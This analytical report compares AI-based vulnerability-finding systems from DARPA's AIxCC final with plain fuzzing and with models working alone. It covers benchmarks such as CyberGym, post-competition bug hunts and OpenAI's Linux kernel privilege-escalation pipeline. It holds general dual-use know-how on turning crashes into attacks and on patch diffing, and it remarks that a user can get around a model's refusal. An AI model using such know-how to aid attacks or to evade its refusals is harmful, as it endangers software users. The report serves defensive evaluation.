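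FuzzingBrain V2 later found both of these flaws, using newer models. For the one that required an encrypted message, the agent first had to notice that two of curl's protocol codes shared a bit, which let an input reach code meant for a different protocol. It then found the encryption key in the source code, encrypted its message and sent the exact text that triggered the flaw. This took 108 attempts, an hour and 40 minutes, and $130. Tools that reported which code had run helped the agent get past an early obstacle.

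The other five unfound flaws were in Java. Zhang and colleagues discuss only those in the PDFBox harness that had six flaws, four hangs and two memory flaws, so the systems or the fuzzer must have found at least one of the six. Once a fuzzer finds an input that causes a hang, it tends to produce many similar ones. A fuzzer that normally runs 5,000 inputs a second loses 125,000 runs to a single 25-second hang. The hang that was easiest to find therefore kept the fuzzers from exploring the code behind it. A system could have patched that hang temporarily and continued fuzzing, but none tried this.

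### Did the gain come from language models?

Zhang and colleagues credit language models with most of the 22 extra flaws. Models were by far the most common addition to plain fuzzing, and only a few teams improved their fuzzers in other ways. Buttercup, RoboDuck and FuzzingBrain consisted mostly of basic parallel fuzzing plus models, and each found several flaws that the plain fuzzer missed. Finding many of those flaws also required the kind of reasoning about code that models are good at.

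BugBuster's results complicate this explanation, because it found at least seven of the 22 flaws although all its PoVs came from fuzzing. It also earned 21.1 points for Java PoVs, almost the same as Buttercup's 21.3. A PoV was worth at most two points, so BugBuster must have found at least 11 flaws in Java, some of which may not have been planted. Plain fuzzing found four. The seeds that BugBuster's models wrote may account for much of the difference, but so may conventional aids such as dictionaries and directed fuzzing.

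An ablation, which removes one component at a time and measures what is lost, could separate these explanations. Zhang and colleagues did not run one on the finalists' systems because of the cost and engineering work. They also warn that a longer run, a different fuzzer or a team's private seeds might have found more than 34 flaws, which would shrink the gain over fuzzing alone.

Sheng and colleagues ran an ablation of FuzzingBrain V2 on the 40 C flaws from the final. They gave the system the right harness and sanitizer for each flaw, and it used Claude models released after the final.

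| Version of FuzzingBrain V2 | Found, out of 40 |
|---|---|
| Complete system | 36 |
| Without the background fuzzer | 35 |
| Without the agent that checks suspected bugs | 30 |
| Without the step that divides the code by feature | 29 |
| Without tools that report what the program did when it ran | 28 |
| Without the fuzzer aimed at suspected bugs | 19 |

The background fuzzer added only one flaw to the total, though without it the average successful delta scan took 24 minutes instead of 12. The fuzzer aimed at suspected bugs seems to matter much more, but it both ran the inputs that the model wrote and mutated the ones that failed. Removing it therefore also left the model unable to test its inputs, so the drop to 19 does not show how much the mutation contributed. Every version tested used language models.

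Plain fuzzing found 30 of the same 40 flaws in Zhang and colleagues' experiment. FuzzingBrain V2 therefore found six more flaws in C code than a well-prepared fuzzer, at a cost of about $1,790 for the whole set. Sheng and colleagues also tested Claude Code, which found 26, fewer than the plain fuzzer, even with up to two hours of human guidance on each challenge. There is no equivalent test for Java, where the finalists had their largest advantage over fuzzing.

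Zhang and colleagues also conclude that a system could have finished in the top three by reliably applying only their laboratory techniques, which were fuzzing and a simple patching agent that uses a language model. Fuzzing alone would have beaten only Lacrosse, because the 34 flaws it found were worth at most 68 points for PoVs.

A rough calculation suggests that such a system would have come close to third place. Atlantis earned an average of 1.85 points for each PoV and 5.5 for each correct patch. At those rates, 34 PoVs would bring in about 63 points, and each correct patch, bundled with its PoV, would add about 9.2. To pass RoboDuck's 210.7 points, the system would need

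(210.7 − 63) / 9.2 ≈ 16.1,

or 17 correct patches for its 34 flaws. The two laboratory patching agents repaired 31 and 33 of all 63 flaws correctly, which is also about half. But those numbers combine three runs of each agent, and the calculation ignores the points the system would lose for its wrong patches. It also assumes that the system would find as many flaws as the laboratory fuzzer without being told which harnesses to run.

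## Previously unknown vulnerabilities found in the final and afterwards

The comparison with plain fuzzing covers only the flaws that the organisers planted. The finalists' systems also found real flaws in the same code. These are better evidence that the systems work on ordinary software, but they can't be used to calculate a success rate because nobody knows how many real flaws remain.

The first was the SQLite3 flaw from the 2024 semifinal. According to Team Atlanta's *Autonomously Uncovering and Fixing a Hidden Vulnerability in SQLite3*, Atlantis found and patched it without help, and the team had not known SQLite3 would be in the contest. Openwall (2024), which hosts a mailing list on open-source security, reported that SQLite's developers received a report of the bug through their usual process and fixed it in the main development version.

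The bug was a null-pointer dereference. Google Project Zero (2024), a security research team at Google, says this find inspired it to try its own agent, Big Sleep, on SQLite. Big Sleep found a more serious memory error that an attacker could have exploited. SQLite's developers fixed the error the day they received the report, before it reached an official release.

### How many real flaws the final produced

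Three sources give different counts of the real flaws found in the final. DARPA announced 18 in August 2025, about five weeks after the systems stopped running. Zhang and colleagues later counted 25 in ten projects. Woeste gives 27 in *Hack to the Future*. She works for the Open Source Technology Improvement Fund (OSTIF), which handled the reports to maintainers.

| Count | C | Java | Total | Patched by the systems |
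|---|---|---|---|---|
| DARPA | 6 | 12 | 18 | 11 |
| Zhang and colleagues | 10 | 15 | 25 | 12 |
| Woeste | not given | not given | 27 | not given |

None of the three explains the differences, which most likely arose because the organisers were still checking crashes when DARPA announced its figure. Woeste describes several rounds of testing before the last issues were confirmed, and the organisers kept updating the data that Zhang and colleagues used. The total also depends on how one groups similar crashes. Nine of the 25 flaws are in PDFBox, and six of those nine have the same description, "stack overflow".

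DARPA also reported that every team had found at least one real flaw, and Zhang and colleagues agree. This is hard to reconcile with Lacrosse's result, because the only vulnerability credited to it seems to have been planted.

Zhang and colleagues withheld the details of the real flaws to protect users, but they list the type of crash for each.

| Type of crash | C | Java |
|---|---|---|
| Stack overflow (too many nested function calls) | 0 | 8 |
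| Out of memory | 0 | 6 |
| Signed integer overflow | 4 | 0 |
| Access outside a buffer | 2 | 0 |
| The program aborted | 2 | 0 |
| Segmentation fault (access to forbidden memory) | 1 | 0 |
| Memory leak | 1 | 0 |
| Class not found | 0 | 1 |

In 14 of the 15 Java cases, the program ran out of stack or memory. A document with thousands of nested elements can cause this if the program calls the same function again for each level. An attacker could use such a flaw to stop a service, but unlike the overrun in the picture library, it doesn't overwrite memory. The flaws most likely to be dangerous are the two buffer errors, in curl and Wireshark, and perhaps the segmentation fault, also in curl.

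The list also has no command injections or path traversals, although several of the planted Java flaws that plain fuzzing missed were of these kinds. Such flaws may be rare in these projects, or the systems may have missed them. The real flaws are therefore weak evidence that the systems can find these kinds of flaws outside the competition's planted set, although doing so was the finalists' clearest advantage over a fuzzer.

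Only two of the 25 came from challenges where the organisers had planted nothing. One was in HertzBeat, a monitoring tool, and the other in Google's healthcare-data-harmonization. The systems found no real flaws in OpenSSL or nDPI, where the organisers had also planted nothing. All 25 were in challenges from the second and third of the final's seven phases. Breakdowns may explain part of this, but Atlantis and BugBuster, which found the most vulnerabilities overall, were still active in the later phases.

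The systems patched 12 of the 25 real flaws, or 48%, compared with about 80% of the planted flaws they found. The problem seems to have been patching C code. According to CyberScoop's *DARPA’s AI Cyber Challenge reveals winning models for automated vulnerability discovery*, the systems patched none of the six C flaws in DARPA's first count, but all except one of the Java flaws.

### What happened when people checked the findings

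Open-source maintainers already had reason to distrust automated reports. Chin and colleagues note that curl closed its bug bounty after AI-written submissions overwhelmed its reviewers, and that the developers of the video software FFmpeg criticised Google for reporting valid bugs without fixes.

The Open Source Security Foundation brought in OSTIF, which hired the security company Ada Logics to reproduce every finding before anyone contacted a maintainer. Kudu Dynamics and the seven teams helped check the findings. Ada Logics reproduced all 27 findings. In several cases, the maintainers received a system's patch along with the report. The details stayed private until a fix was out or the standard 90 days had passed.

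Maintainers did not always consider a crash that Ada Logics could reproduce to be a vulnerability. Woeste gives the example of Apache POI, whose published security policy is that users should expect any type of exception when the library processes a document. Programs that use POI are supposed to catch these exceptions, so such findings did not count as security flaws. Zhang and colleagues list four real flaws in POI, three that exhausted memory and one that exhausted the stack.

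This may have affected more than POI. Woeste names six affected projects: curl, shadowsocks-libev, healthcare-data-harmonization, HertzBeat, Little CMS and Mongoose. These account for ten of the 25 flaws that Zhang and colleagues list. The other 15 are in PDFBox, POI, systemd and Wireshark. If Woeste named only projects with findings that counted as security problems, those 15 did not count. But she does not say this directly, and she does not say how many findings maintainers accepted.

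Other findings were no longer new. OSS-Fuzz had already reported one that the project had not yet fixed. DARPA mentions a C flaw that maintainers found and patched at about the same time as the systems did. Other code changes fixed some of the remaining flaws before Ada Logics could reproduce them.

Woeste thinks some of these early fixes happened because the teams had already given the projects their fuzzing harnesses, which then found the same bugs. If so, ordinary fuzzing could find those bugs with a suitable harness. Nobody has measured how common this was, because the laboratory test of ordinary fuzzing counted only planted bugs. The real bugs from the final therefore show that the combined systems can find new bugs, but not that finding them required a language model.

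Woeste mainly recommends that a system read a project's documentation and check which kinds of bug the maintainers treat as security problems before reporting anything. The final did not reward this because any qualifying crash could earn points.

### The follow-on prizes

The $1.4 million that DARPA and ARPA-H added after the final was limited to $10,000 per project, according to Cybersecurity Dive. Teams proposed projects to examine, and DARPA reviewed the proposals and followed how the teams worked with the maintainers.

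When the programme ended in March 2026, the teams had found 83 vulnerabilities in more than 30 projects, including Android, Linux, SQLite and the data-storage program Redis. DARPA paid the teams $830,000, an average of about $119,000 each.

The payments are hard to reconcile with the limit of $10,000 per project. A total of $830,000 would require at least 83 awards, so if there were only 30 or 40 projects, several teams must often have earned money for the same one. But the total is also exactly $10,000 for each of the 83 vulnerabilities, which suggests that DARPA may have paid per vulnerability.

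The published total doesn't separate flaws that maintainers have fixed from those still open. Woeste describes in more detail what three of the teams have found since the competition.

| Team | Vulnerabilities | Where | Maintainers' response |
|---|---|---|---|
| FuzzingBrain | 62 | 26 projects, including the printing system CUPS and the reverse-engineering tool Ghidra | 43 confirmed, 36 patched |
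| Team Atlanta, using OSS-CRS | 25 | 16 projects, including PHP and the boot loader U-Boot | 9 fixed, 8 more confirmed |
| 42-b3yond-6ug | 22 | 12 in the Linux kernel and related components, 10 in other projects | not given |

These figures probably overlap with the 83, so the two can't be added together. For FuzzingBrain and Team Atlanta together, maintainers had confirmed or fixed 60 of 87 findings, or 69%. The other 27 may include real bugs, since some maintainers may not have answered yet. A confirmation is better evidence than a crash alone, because someone who knows the project has accepted that the bug is real.

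There is much less evidence of what the maintainers thought of the reports. Woeste says the organisers asked the projects about their experience of the competition and the disclosure process, but does not include their answers. The favourable comments in Cybersecurity Dive come from DARPA and the teams.

People made many of the important decisions, including which projects to search. A team that knows where bugs are likely will find more of them than one that picks projects at random. The total of 83 also does not show how many projects the teams searched without success, or how much they spent on them.

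The teams changed their systems after the final. Cybersecurity Dive reports that they had to make the systems accept a wider range of inputs and produce reports that people could read. Theori turned its work into a commercial product, Xint, which has found flaws in the database programs Redis, Postgres and MariaDB. Trail of Bits built a new system to examine the compiled code in medical devices, for a project with the US Department of Health and Human Services. Later finds are therefore evidence of what the teams can now do with this approach, rather than a further test of the seven systems that competed.

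DARPA had more trouble reaching critical infrastructure operators. Tyler Nighswander of Theori said his company had signed agreements with fewer than five of them. Some operators did not understand how the systems would work on their equipment, some thought their own security staff were sufficient, and others could not get permission. Much of the benefit so far has come indirectly, through open-source packages that equipment makers build into their products.

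### Ten bugs from a reduced version of Atlantis

In the best-documented search after the competition, Chin and colleagues tested OSS-CRS, and the reduced Atlantis found ten previously unknown bugs in eight projects. The researchers chose OSS-Fuzz projects in C, C++ and Java, with between 3,000 and 1.96 million lines of code, including databases, parsers, network servers and cryptographic libraries. Some projects were new to OSS-Fuzz, while others had been heavily fuzzed for years.

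For each project, Atlantis had 16 processor cores, 64 GB of memory, 24 hours and $50 for language models. If the researchers ran it once per project, the most it could have used was

8 × 24 × 16 = 3,072 core-hours and 8 × $50 = $400.

The models therefore cost at most $40 per bug, and three of the ten bugs were of high severity. In the final, Atlantis's models cost about $680 per vulnerability, but that included writing patches and judging SARIF reports. Neither figure includes the time people spent preparing the system and dealing with its findings.

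Most of the ten bugs were memory errors in C. The others included faults in how a program checked the structure of its data or converted numbers. When Chin and colleagues wrote their paper, maintainers had fixed three of the bugs, confirmed a fourth, and not responded to the other six. The system wrote and tested the patches, but the researchers reviewed each one by hand before sending it. They reported the bugs the way each project preferred.

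This search avoids some of the weaknesses of the prize programme. The budget was fixed, and the researchers state that they did not choose projects based on where they expected to find bugs. They did consider how widely people used each project and how much its security mattered. It is unclear whether the ten bugs came from all eight projects or only some of them.

The history of OSS-Fuzz allows a rough comparison with ordinary fuzzing. If a bug had been in a heavily fuzzed project for years, Google's fuzzers probably had many chances to find it before Atlantis did so within a day. But if the bug was in recent code or a newly added project, the fuzzers may not have had enough time. Chin and colleagues do not say how many of the ten bugs belong to each group. They also report no results for their libFuzzer baseline on these eight projects with the same computing power and time.

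## What a test of the model alone leaves out

The two baselines for judging the finalists' systems are plain fuzzing and a language model alone. Most published scores for a model's security ability come from tests of the model alone.

These tests have become more demanding. *FuzzingBrain-Bench V1* (Sheng, Kezic and colleagues, 2026) sorts them into four generations. In the first, a model reads one function and labels it vulnerable or safe. In the second, it must also describe the flaw. The third requires an input that crashes the real program through one chosen flaw, and the fourth accepts a crash through any flaw.

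### Two tests and the tools they allow

After the final, the FuzzingBrain team adapted its system to build a leaderboard for language models. Sheng and colleagues took 36 challenges from the three rehearsals, 16 in C and 20 in Java. A single model writes all the PoVs and patches, whereas the competition system could switch between models from three companies. The model gets one machine, one hour, the harness that leads to the flaw, and precomputed data on which functions call which. As in the final, a PoV earns 2 points and a patch 6, but there is no bonus for speed and no penalty for mistakes.

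The leaderboard only partly tests the model alone, because each model still runs with FuzzingBrain's prompts and control code. It can rank models within that scaffold, but the scores don't show how well they would do outside it. FuzzingBrain's announcement reports significant differences between models, with some better at proofs of vulnerability (PoVs) and others at patches, but gives no scores.

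*CyberGym* (Wang, Shi and colleagues, 2026) fits the definition better and is much larger. It contains 1,507 flaws that OSS-Fuzz had found in 188 projects, mostly in C and C++. In the main task, an agent receives a description of the flaw, typically about 24 words long, and the source code from just before the fix. It must write an input that crashes this version but not the fixed one. The agent can search the code, run commands and submit inputs, and it sees the program's output after each submission. In most of the original tests, it had up to 100 steps.

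With the models of 2025, the best scores were 17.9% for Claude Sonnet 4 on the full set and 22.0% for GPT-5 on a sample of 300 tasks. Scores have risen sharply since. TrendAI, a security vendor whose own system is in first place, gave these standings in an account from around August 2026:

| Entry | Kind | Flaws reproduced |
|---|---|---|
| TrendAI's AESIR | Combined system | 97% |
| Sangfor AI | Combined system | 93.2% |
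| Microsoft's MDASH | Combined system | 91% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | Model | 84.5% |
| Claude Mythos 5 | Model | 83.8% |

The gap between the combined systems and the models alone fits the view that testing a model alone understates what people can do with it. That view rests on the claims that a fuzzer supplies inputs the model would not guess, that a sanitizer makes unreliable guesses useful, and that different systems find different flaws.

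### Inputs that a model would not write

A fuzzer tries inputs without first predicting which will work, so it can reach some that a model is unlikely to write. Sheng and colleagues report that FuzzingBrain V2's checking agent dismissed a real flaw in Wireshark as a false alarm. The system makes fuzzer seeds even from dismissed suspicions, and in this case the seeds led to a crash that exposed the flaw. A model working alone would probably have missed it.

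Long inputs used to be a particular weakness of models. Claude Sonnet 4 solved 55% of the CyberGym tasks whose known PoV was under 10 bytes, but no more than 15% in any group with PoVs over 100 bytes. A fuzzer can avoid this difficulty by starting from a long, valid file. But newer models have largely overcome it. PoVs over 100 bytes account for 65.7% of the tasks, so a model that solved every shorter task would still need to solve

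(84.5 − 34.3) / 65.7 ≈ 76%

of the longer ones to reach GPT-5.6 Sol's score.

More recent evidence suggests that a separate fuzzer now adds little to a strong agent. For *CRSBench Results*, the Open Source Security Foundation (OpenSSF) ran each project's own fuzzer and a Claude Code agent with Claude Opus 4.6 on the same 304 flaws.

| | Agent found it | Agent missed it |
|---|---|---|
| Fuzzer found it | 74 | 6 |
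| Fuzzer missed it | 170 | 54 |

The fuzzer found six flaws that the agent missed, which would raise the agent's total of 244 by only about 2.5%. But the two ran separately, so the table leaves out any flaws that can be found only when they exchange information, like seven of the 54 in Team Atlanta's Gondar experiment.

Some tests exclude fuzzing on purpose. In FuzzingBrain-Bench, the model can submit inputs to the harness one at a time but can't open the harness program and fuzz it. Sheng and colleagues argue that the score would otherwise reflect how long the model was allowed to fuzz rather than how well it understood the code. The restriction is sensible for comparing models, but it removes a tool that any real user could add.

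Claude Opus 4.8 crashed the program in 60 of the benchmark's 77 challenges but earned only 196 of 579 points. The model looks much weaker by points because full marks require three different crashes in every challenge, including the 13 in which none of the three tested models could crash the program.

### Many attempts and a reliable check

A model's report of a flaw is weak evidence by itself. A sanitizer makes the report easy to check, so a system can tolerate a model that is wrong most of the time.

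One CyberGym task involved GraphicsMagick, an image library that needed at least five bytes in a certain part of a file but didn't check the length. An agent first left that part empty, but the program skipped empty parts, so nothing happened. The agent then added one byte, and the sanitizer reported a read past the end of a buffer. The agent would have failed if the test had allowed only one answer.

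Suppose a model triggers a flaw in 5% of its attempts, and each attempt is independent of the others. The chance that 50 attempts all fail is 0.95⁵⁰, so the chance of at least one success is

1 − 0.95⁵⁰ ≈ 0.92.

A test with a single attempt would give this model a score of 5%. A system that makes 50 attempts and keeps only the inputs that crash the program would succeed 92% of the time. Without the sanitizer, the user would have 50 inputs, of which two or three work on average, and no quick way to tell which.

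In practice, attempts often fail for the same reason. A model that misunderstands a file format once will probably misunderstand it again. The table shows how much this matters when the average success rate for a single attempt is 5% in every row.

| How success is spread over the flaws | Share found in 50 attempts |
|---|---|
| 5% on every flaw | 92% |
| 10% on half of them, 0% on the rest | 50% |
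| 50% on one in ten, 0% on the rest | 10% |

For a flaw with success rate *p*, the chance of at least one success in *k* attempts is 1 − (1 − *p*)ᵏ. This curve flattens as *p* rises, so when rates vary between flaws, the expected number of flaws solved is lower than if every flaw had the average rate. If the rate for a flaw is zero, extra attempts won't help, and only a change of method, such as a different model or a fuzzer, can.

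OpenSSF's results show the effect on real flaws. The Claude Code agent succeeded in 62.9% of its attempts. If the flaws had been equally hard and the attempts independent, three attempts would have found

1 − 0.371³ ≈ 95%

of them. The agent found 80.3%. It triggered those flaws in about 2.4 of three attempts on average, and the other 60 in none. An attempt also cost $17.07 in model calls, so 50 attempts at one task would cost about $850.

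Repeated attempts also need a check that wrong answers can't pass. The sanitizer is a good check for PoVs, but many wrong patches pass every automatic check, so a system that keeps trying until a patch passes may stop at a wrong one.

CyberGym captures some of the benefit of repetition because its agents can revise an input many times. The calculation is a stronger criticism of tests that accept only one answer. But a high limit on attempts doesn't help if the model stops before reaching it. OpenAI's o4-mini often paused to ask the user for confirmation and solved only 2.5% of the CyberGym tasks. On FuzzingBrain-Bench, Opus 4.8 used a median of 51 of its 100 turns, although it was prompted to search as thoroughly as possible. A scaffold could restart a model that stops early.

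A model may also refuse the task. Vals AI, which runs a similar test with 60 PoV tasks, counts refusals as failures. This scoring is reasonable for a customer choosing a product, but it understates what the model could do for someone who got around the refusal.

### Different systems find different flaws

When Wang and colleagues tested eleven models on CyberGym, the best solved 17.9% of the tasks, and 27.2% were solved by at least one model. They also ran GPT-4.1 in four scaffolds. It solved 9.4% of the tasks in the best scaffold and 18.4% in at least one of the four.

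These figures overstate the benefit of variety. Together, the eleven models had eleven chances at each task, and Wang and colleagues do not report running the best model eleven times for comparison. In Team Atlanta's PatchIsland experiment, repeated runs of one good patching agent did almost as well as five different agents. The gain may also be smaller when the models are strong and closely related. On FuzzingBrain-Bench, three Claude models together crashed 64 programs, four more than the best one alone.

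TrendAI leads GPT-5.6 Sol by about 190 of the 1,507 tasks in the CyberGym standings, which suggests that combined systems still have an advantage. TrendAI says about 30% of its proofs needed no calls to a language model. But the standings don't compare the same model with and without the extra tools on an equal budget. Part of the lead may come from spending more or from using several models.

CyberGym gives an agent no credit for triggering a different flaw from the one in the description. In the original tests, the agents' inputs crashed the fixed version of a program 759 times. Most of these crashes no longer occurred in the latest versions, but the rest led the researchers to nine previously unknown flaws. For this reason, FuzzingBrain-Bench credits any crash outside the harness.

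### Reasons to doubt the comparison

No experiment has measured how much of a finalist's result came from its language models. The ablation of FuzzingBrain V2 comes closest. The background fuzzer triggered 21 of the 36 flaws the complete system found, yet the version without it still found 35. Both the fuzzer and the rest of the system could find most of those flaws, so they can't be credited to either one alone, which makes each part's contribution difficult to measure.

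On CyberGym, the choice of model mattered more than the scaffold. GPT-4.1 scored between 7.2% and 9.4% across four scaffolds, while the eleven models scored between 0.1% and 17.9% when they all used the same scaffold. Letting GPT-5 reason longer raised its score from 7.7% to 22.0%. But the four scaffolds were general coding agents and agents for hacking contests, so the comparison doesn't measure what a full cyber reasoning system would add.

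The whole system's performance matters more than each part's share of it when judging what someone can do today, but the shares matter for forecasts. If the model accounts for most of the performance, a better model should improve the whole system quickly, and the advantage of building an elaborate system should shrink.

The final also understated what the combined systems could do, because so many broke down. Sheng and colleagues report that FuzzingBrain submitted nothing after the fourth day, and that the logs that might have helped identify the cause disappeared with the rented machines. A missing parameter in one function call also made its patch tests crash silently, so it submitted many patches without testing them against known PoVs. A bare-model test in a prepared container avoids most such problems, so comparing its score with a result from the final can make the combined systems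 look less useful than they are.

The difference in spending favors the combined systems. The finalists spent an average of about $960 per challenge, including cloud computing and patching, while Opus 4.8's run of FuzzingBrain-Bench cost $2.51 per challenge in model calls. If a combined system finds more than a model on its own, the larger budget may explain much of the difference.

The competition's rules also shaped what the teams built, since patches and bundles offered most of the points. A team that wanted only to find flaws could have skipped patching and bundling and let its models run for longer. The final therefore doesn't show how well the same people could have done at finding flaws alone.

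Finally, both kinds of test give a system help that it might not have elsewhere: source code, a working build, a way to feed in inputs and a definition of success as a crash. CyberGym also describes the flaw, and the FuzzingBrain leaderboard supplies the right harness. With this help, a bare model can score higher than it would if it had to find the flaws itself. Without the description, GPT-4.1 reproduced 3.5% of the CyberGym flaws instead of 9.4%.

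CyberGym's choice of flaws may have the opposite effect. The finalists found 22 planted vulnerabilities that plain fuzzing missed, most of them in Java. CyberGym has few flaws like those Java ones, because a fuzzer found every flaw in the set and nearly all are memory errors in C or C++.

### From crashes to attacks

A low score on a test of the model alone is weak evidence that the model is harmless, because a user can give it more attempts and combine it with tools and other models. If the test measures whether a model can trigger crashes, a high score is not good evidence that it can carry out an attack. Of the 77 flaws used in FuzzingBrain-Bench, 32 are not memory-safety errors, and many of those 32 would only let an attacker stop a program or exhaust its memory.

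ExploitBench measures how far a model gets beyond causing a crash in 41 environments with known flaws. Anthropic reports that every model tested could reach or trigger the flaws. Only models from Claude Opus 4.6 onwards made any progress towards controlling memory inside the sandbox of V8, the JavaScript engine in Google's Chrome browser. Escaping that sandbox is a further, much harder step.

Claude Mythos 5 also scored very differently on two tests. It reproduced 83.8% of the CyberGym flaws, but its average success rate on CyScenarioBench, a set of longer attack scenarios, was 36.7%, according to Doroshenko's newsletter. That was the best result of nine models. The tests measure different tasks, so the size of the gap has no precise meaning, but the results show that a model can score near the maximum on a crash test and still have much room to improve on harder tests.

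People also disagree about how well benchmark scores measure danger. Anthropic considered an earlier model, Mythos Preview, so dangerous that it launched a programme costing over $100 million to secure important software. According to Epoch AI's *Are Mythos’ cyber capabilities overhyped?* (2026), some sceptics pointed out that GPT-5.5 matched it on a range of cyber benchmarks. That comparison shows how dangerous either model is only if the benchmarks measure what an attacker needs. Evaluating danger therefore requires measuring exploitation directly, with the tools and number of attempts available to a capable attacker.

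The tools that produce PoVs are useful to both defenders and attackers. A defender uses a PoV to convince a maintainer that a flaw is real and to test the patch, while an attacker can use the same file as the first step towards an exploit.

Delta scans are also useful to attackers, who have long compared a program before and after a security fix to find the flaw, then attacked users who had not yet updated. CyberGym includes a version of this task. GPT-4.1 reproduced 13.1% of the flaws when given the crash's stack trace, and 17.1% when also given the fix and the corrected code. The final included no such task, but the systems did well on delta scans, which also start from a code change.

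Attackers have less to do than defenders. They don't have to write a patch, persuade maintainers to accept it, or get users to install it. They may also need only one flaw. In the last row of the table on repeated attempts, a system finds one flaw in ten. A defender would still have 90% of the flaws left to find, but an attacker with enough targets would probably find one that works.

But the same unevenness helps a defender who runs the system first, because an attacker with that system would be likely to find the same flaws. The protection is weaker against an attacker with a different system. Wang and colleagues ran two models on 431 open-source projects without describing any flaws to them. GPT-5 found 22 previously unknown flaws, and GPT-4.1 found seven, four of which GPT-5 also found. Fixing everything GPT-5 found would have left three flaws that GPT-4.1, the weaker model, could find.

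## How newer models with simpler tooling perform on the same kind of work

The finalists built their systems around the models of early 2025. Models have since become much stronger, and many programmers now use general-purpose coding agents such as Claude Code and Codex. These agents can search code, edit files and run commands, but they come without fuzzers or other specialised security tools. If better models make elaborate systems unnecessary, these agents should now be able to do much of what the finalists' systems did.

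### Ten coding agents on the final's planted flaws

Team Atlanta, which won the final, tested coding agents on the final's 63 planted flaws in *Patching Vulnerabilities with Coding Agents in 2026* (2026). The team used five models: Claude Opus 4.5 and 4.6, GPT-5.2 Codex, GPT-5.3 Codex and Gemini 3 Pro. Each model ran in its own company's agent framework, the software that gives a model tools and runs it in a loop, and in GitHub's Copilot, which accepts models from several companies. That made ten pairings of model and framework, all with the versions available in February 2026.

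An agent received the source code, the build tools, an input that crashed the program and the crash log. It ran with default settings and no special prompt. It had up to three attempts at each flaw and received the error output after each failure. A patch counted as successful if it compiled, stopped the crash and passed the project's tests. The team then reviewed all 630 patches by hand and cross-checked 456 of them.

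| | Passed the automatic checks | Correct | Wrong, as a share of those that passed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Code with Claude 3.7 Sonnet, 2025 | 53 | 33 | 38% |
| Weakest pairing, 2026 | about 60 | about 36 | about 40% |
| Best pairing, 2026 | about 56 | about 45 | about 20% |

The 2026 counts of passing patches are calculated from the other two columns. Judging by these counts, most of the progress probably would not have shown up in automatic checks. The best pairing fixed about 12 more flaws than the 2025 agent but passed the checks on only about three more. The weakest pairing passed the checks on more flaws than the best one did.

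A single coding agent that anyone can install now repairs about as many planted flaws as all seven finalists repaired together, which was 43. Unlike the finalists, though, the agent was given a proof of vulnerability (PoV) for every flaw.

The later test used a newer version of Claude Code as well as newer models, so the comparison with 2025 doesn't isolate the effect of the models. The ten pairings of model and framework separate the two effects better. Moving from Claude Opus 4.5 to 4.6 clearly improved the results, while changing the framework usually made a difference of only a few patches. With Opus 4.6, Copilot even did better than Claude Code, and with GPT-5.3 it did better than Codex.

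Team Atlanta conclude that the choice of model matters more than the choice of framework. That conclusion rests largely on one jump between two versions of Opus, since the other models were fairly close together. The team ran each pairing only once, so chance could explain a gap of a few patches. All four frameworks are general-purpose, so the test doesn't show what a specialised patching system would add to the same models.

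Newer models may also have memorised more of the projects' original code, which is public and doesn't contain the planted flaws. That would help them restore a function the organisers had altered, but it wouldn't help with a flaw that was already in the original code.

The reviewers found 145 patches that passed every automatic check but were wrong, spread over 34 flaws. Some patches had more than one fault.

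| Fault | Patches | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Changes or breaks normal behaviour | 55 | Adds the right null check, but also returns early and skips later steps |
| Treats the symptom | 38 | Enlarges a buffer instead of correcting the miscalculated length |
| Adds a check that is too weak | 28 | Limits requests for memory, but still allows huge ones |
| Misuses a function or type | 15 | Trusts the length that a network packet gives for itself |
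| Chooses the wrong defence | 15 | Restricts remote lookups in the logging library Log4j instead of turning them off |
| Reviewers disagreed | 4 | A reasonable but imperfect fix |

As a simple remedy, the team then had several agents patch the same flaw and another agent choose the best of the patches that had passed. They told the choosing agent, Copilot with GPT-5.3 Codex, only that the candidates might still be wrong. With three to ten candidates, its choices were at least as good overall as the best single agent's patches. Three candidates worked best on average, and adding more raised the cost without reliably helping.

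Team Atlanta suggest that comparing patches makes a superficial one easier to spot, because it sits next to one that fixes the cause. Atlantis had taken the first patch that passed. But the team did not test choosing among three patches from the best agent alone, so the gain may come from having several attempts rather than several different agents. Choosing among patches also can't help when all of them are wrong.

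### Searching for flaws with little scaffolding

The evidence from early 2026 on finding flaws consists mostly of reported successes. Anthropic reported that Claude Opus 4.6 found serious vulnerabilities without task-specific tools, custom scaffolding or special prompts. The model read the code much as a human researcher would, for example by studying an old fix and looking for similar bugs that the developers had missed. Axios' *Anthropic's new model is a pro at finding security flaws* (2026) reported that the model had found more than 500 previously unknown, high-severity flaws in open-source libraries.

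Nicholas Carlini, a researcher at Anthropic, also used Claude Code to find several remotely exploitable flaws in the Linux kernel. According to *Claude Code Found a Linux Vulnerability Hidden for 23 Years*, he had never found one before.

These discoveries show that a strong model in a simple loop can find real flaws in heavily tested software, but not that it finds more than a combined system would, because nobody ran a combined system on the same code with the same budget. The model in a simple loop still has tools, since Claude Code can compile and run a program.

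### OpenAI's search of the Linux kernel

The largest published search uses a much stronger model, but its design is not especially simple. OpenAI's *A thousand fewer paths to root* describes a pipeline that runs without human help and searches the Linux kernel for local privilege-escalation flaws, which let someone with an ordinary account on a computer take full control of it. OpenAI reported on 4 November 2026 that the pipeline had validated 948 of these flaws and generated patches for them in one run, at a cost of $1.2 million in model calls.

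The pipeline had four stages:

1. Discovery. Agents called scouts and analysts narrowed the kernel down to the most promising code and listed suspected flaws in it.
2. Validation. Agents wrote tests for the suspected flaws to remove false alarms.
3. Exploitability assessment. Agents tried to show that a flaw really gave an ordinary user full control.
4. Patch generation. Agents wrote a fix.

*948 уязвимостей в ядре Linux с подтверждёнными эксплоитами для получения прав root* (2026), from the Russian technology site OpenNET, reports that the pipeline narrowed its search to 2.8 million lines, or 7% of the kernel's code. It identified 1,724 flaws, of which 948 gave full control and 291 leaked information. Only 21 of the attacks that gave full control also worked on the hardened system that Google uses for its kernelCTF contest, so the danger of a flaw depends heavily on how a computer is set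 up.

Agents ran their tests on real copies of Linux in isolated virtual machines, so a suspected vulnerability counted only if the attack worked. This is a stricter standard than the one in the AIxCC final, where a crash was enough. The patches did not have to meet an equally strict standard. OpenAI counts the patches that the pipeline generated, and Team Atlanta's results give reason to expect that some of them are wrong.

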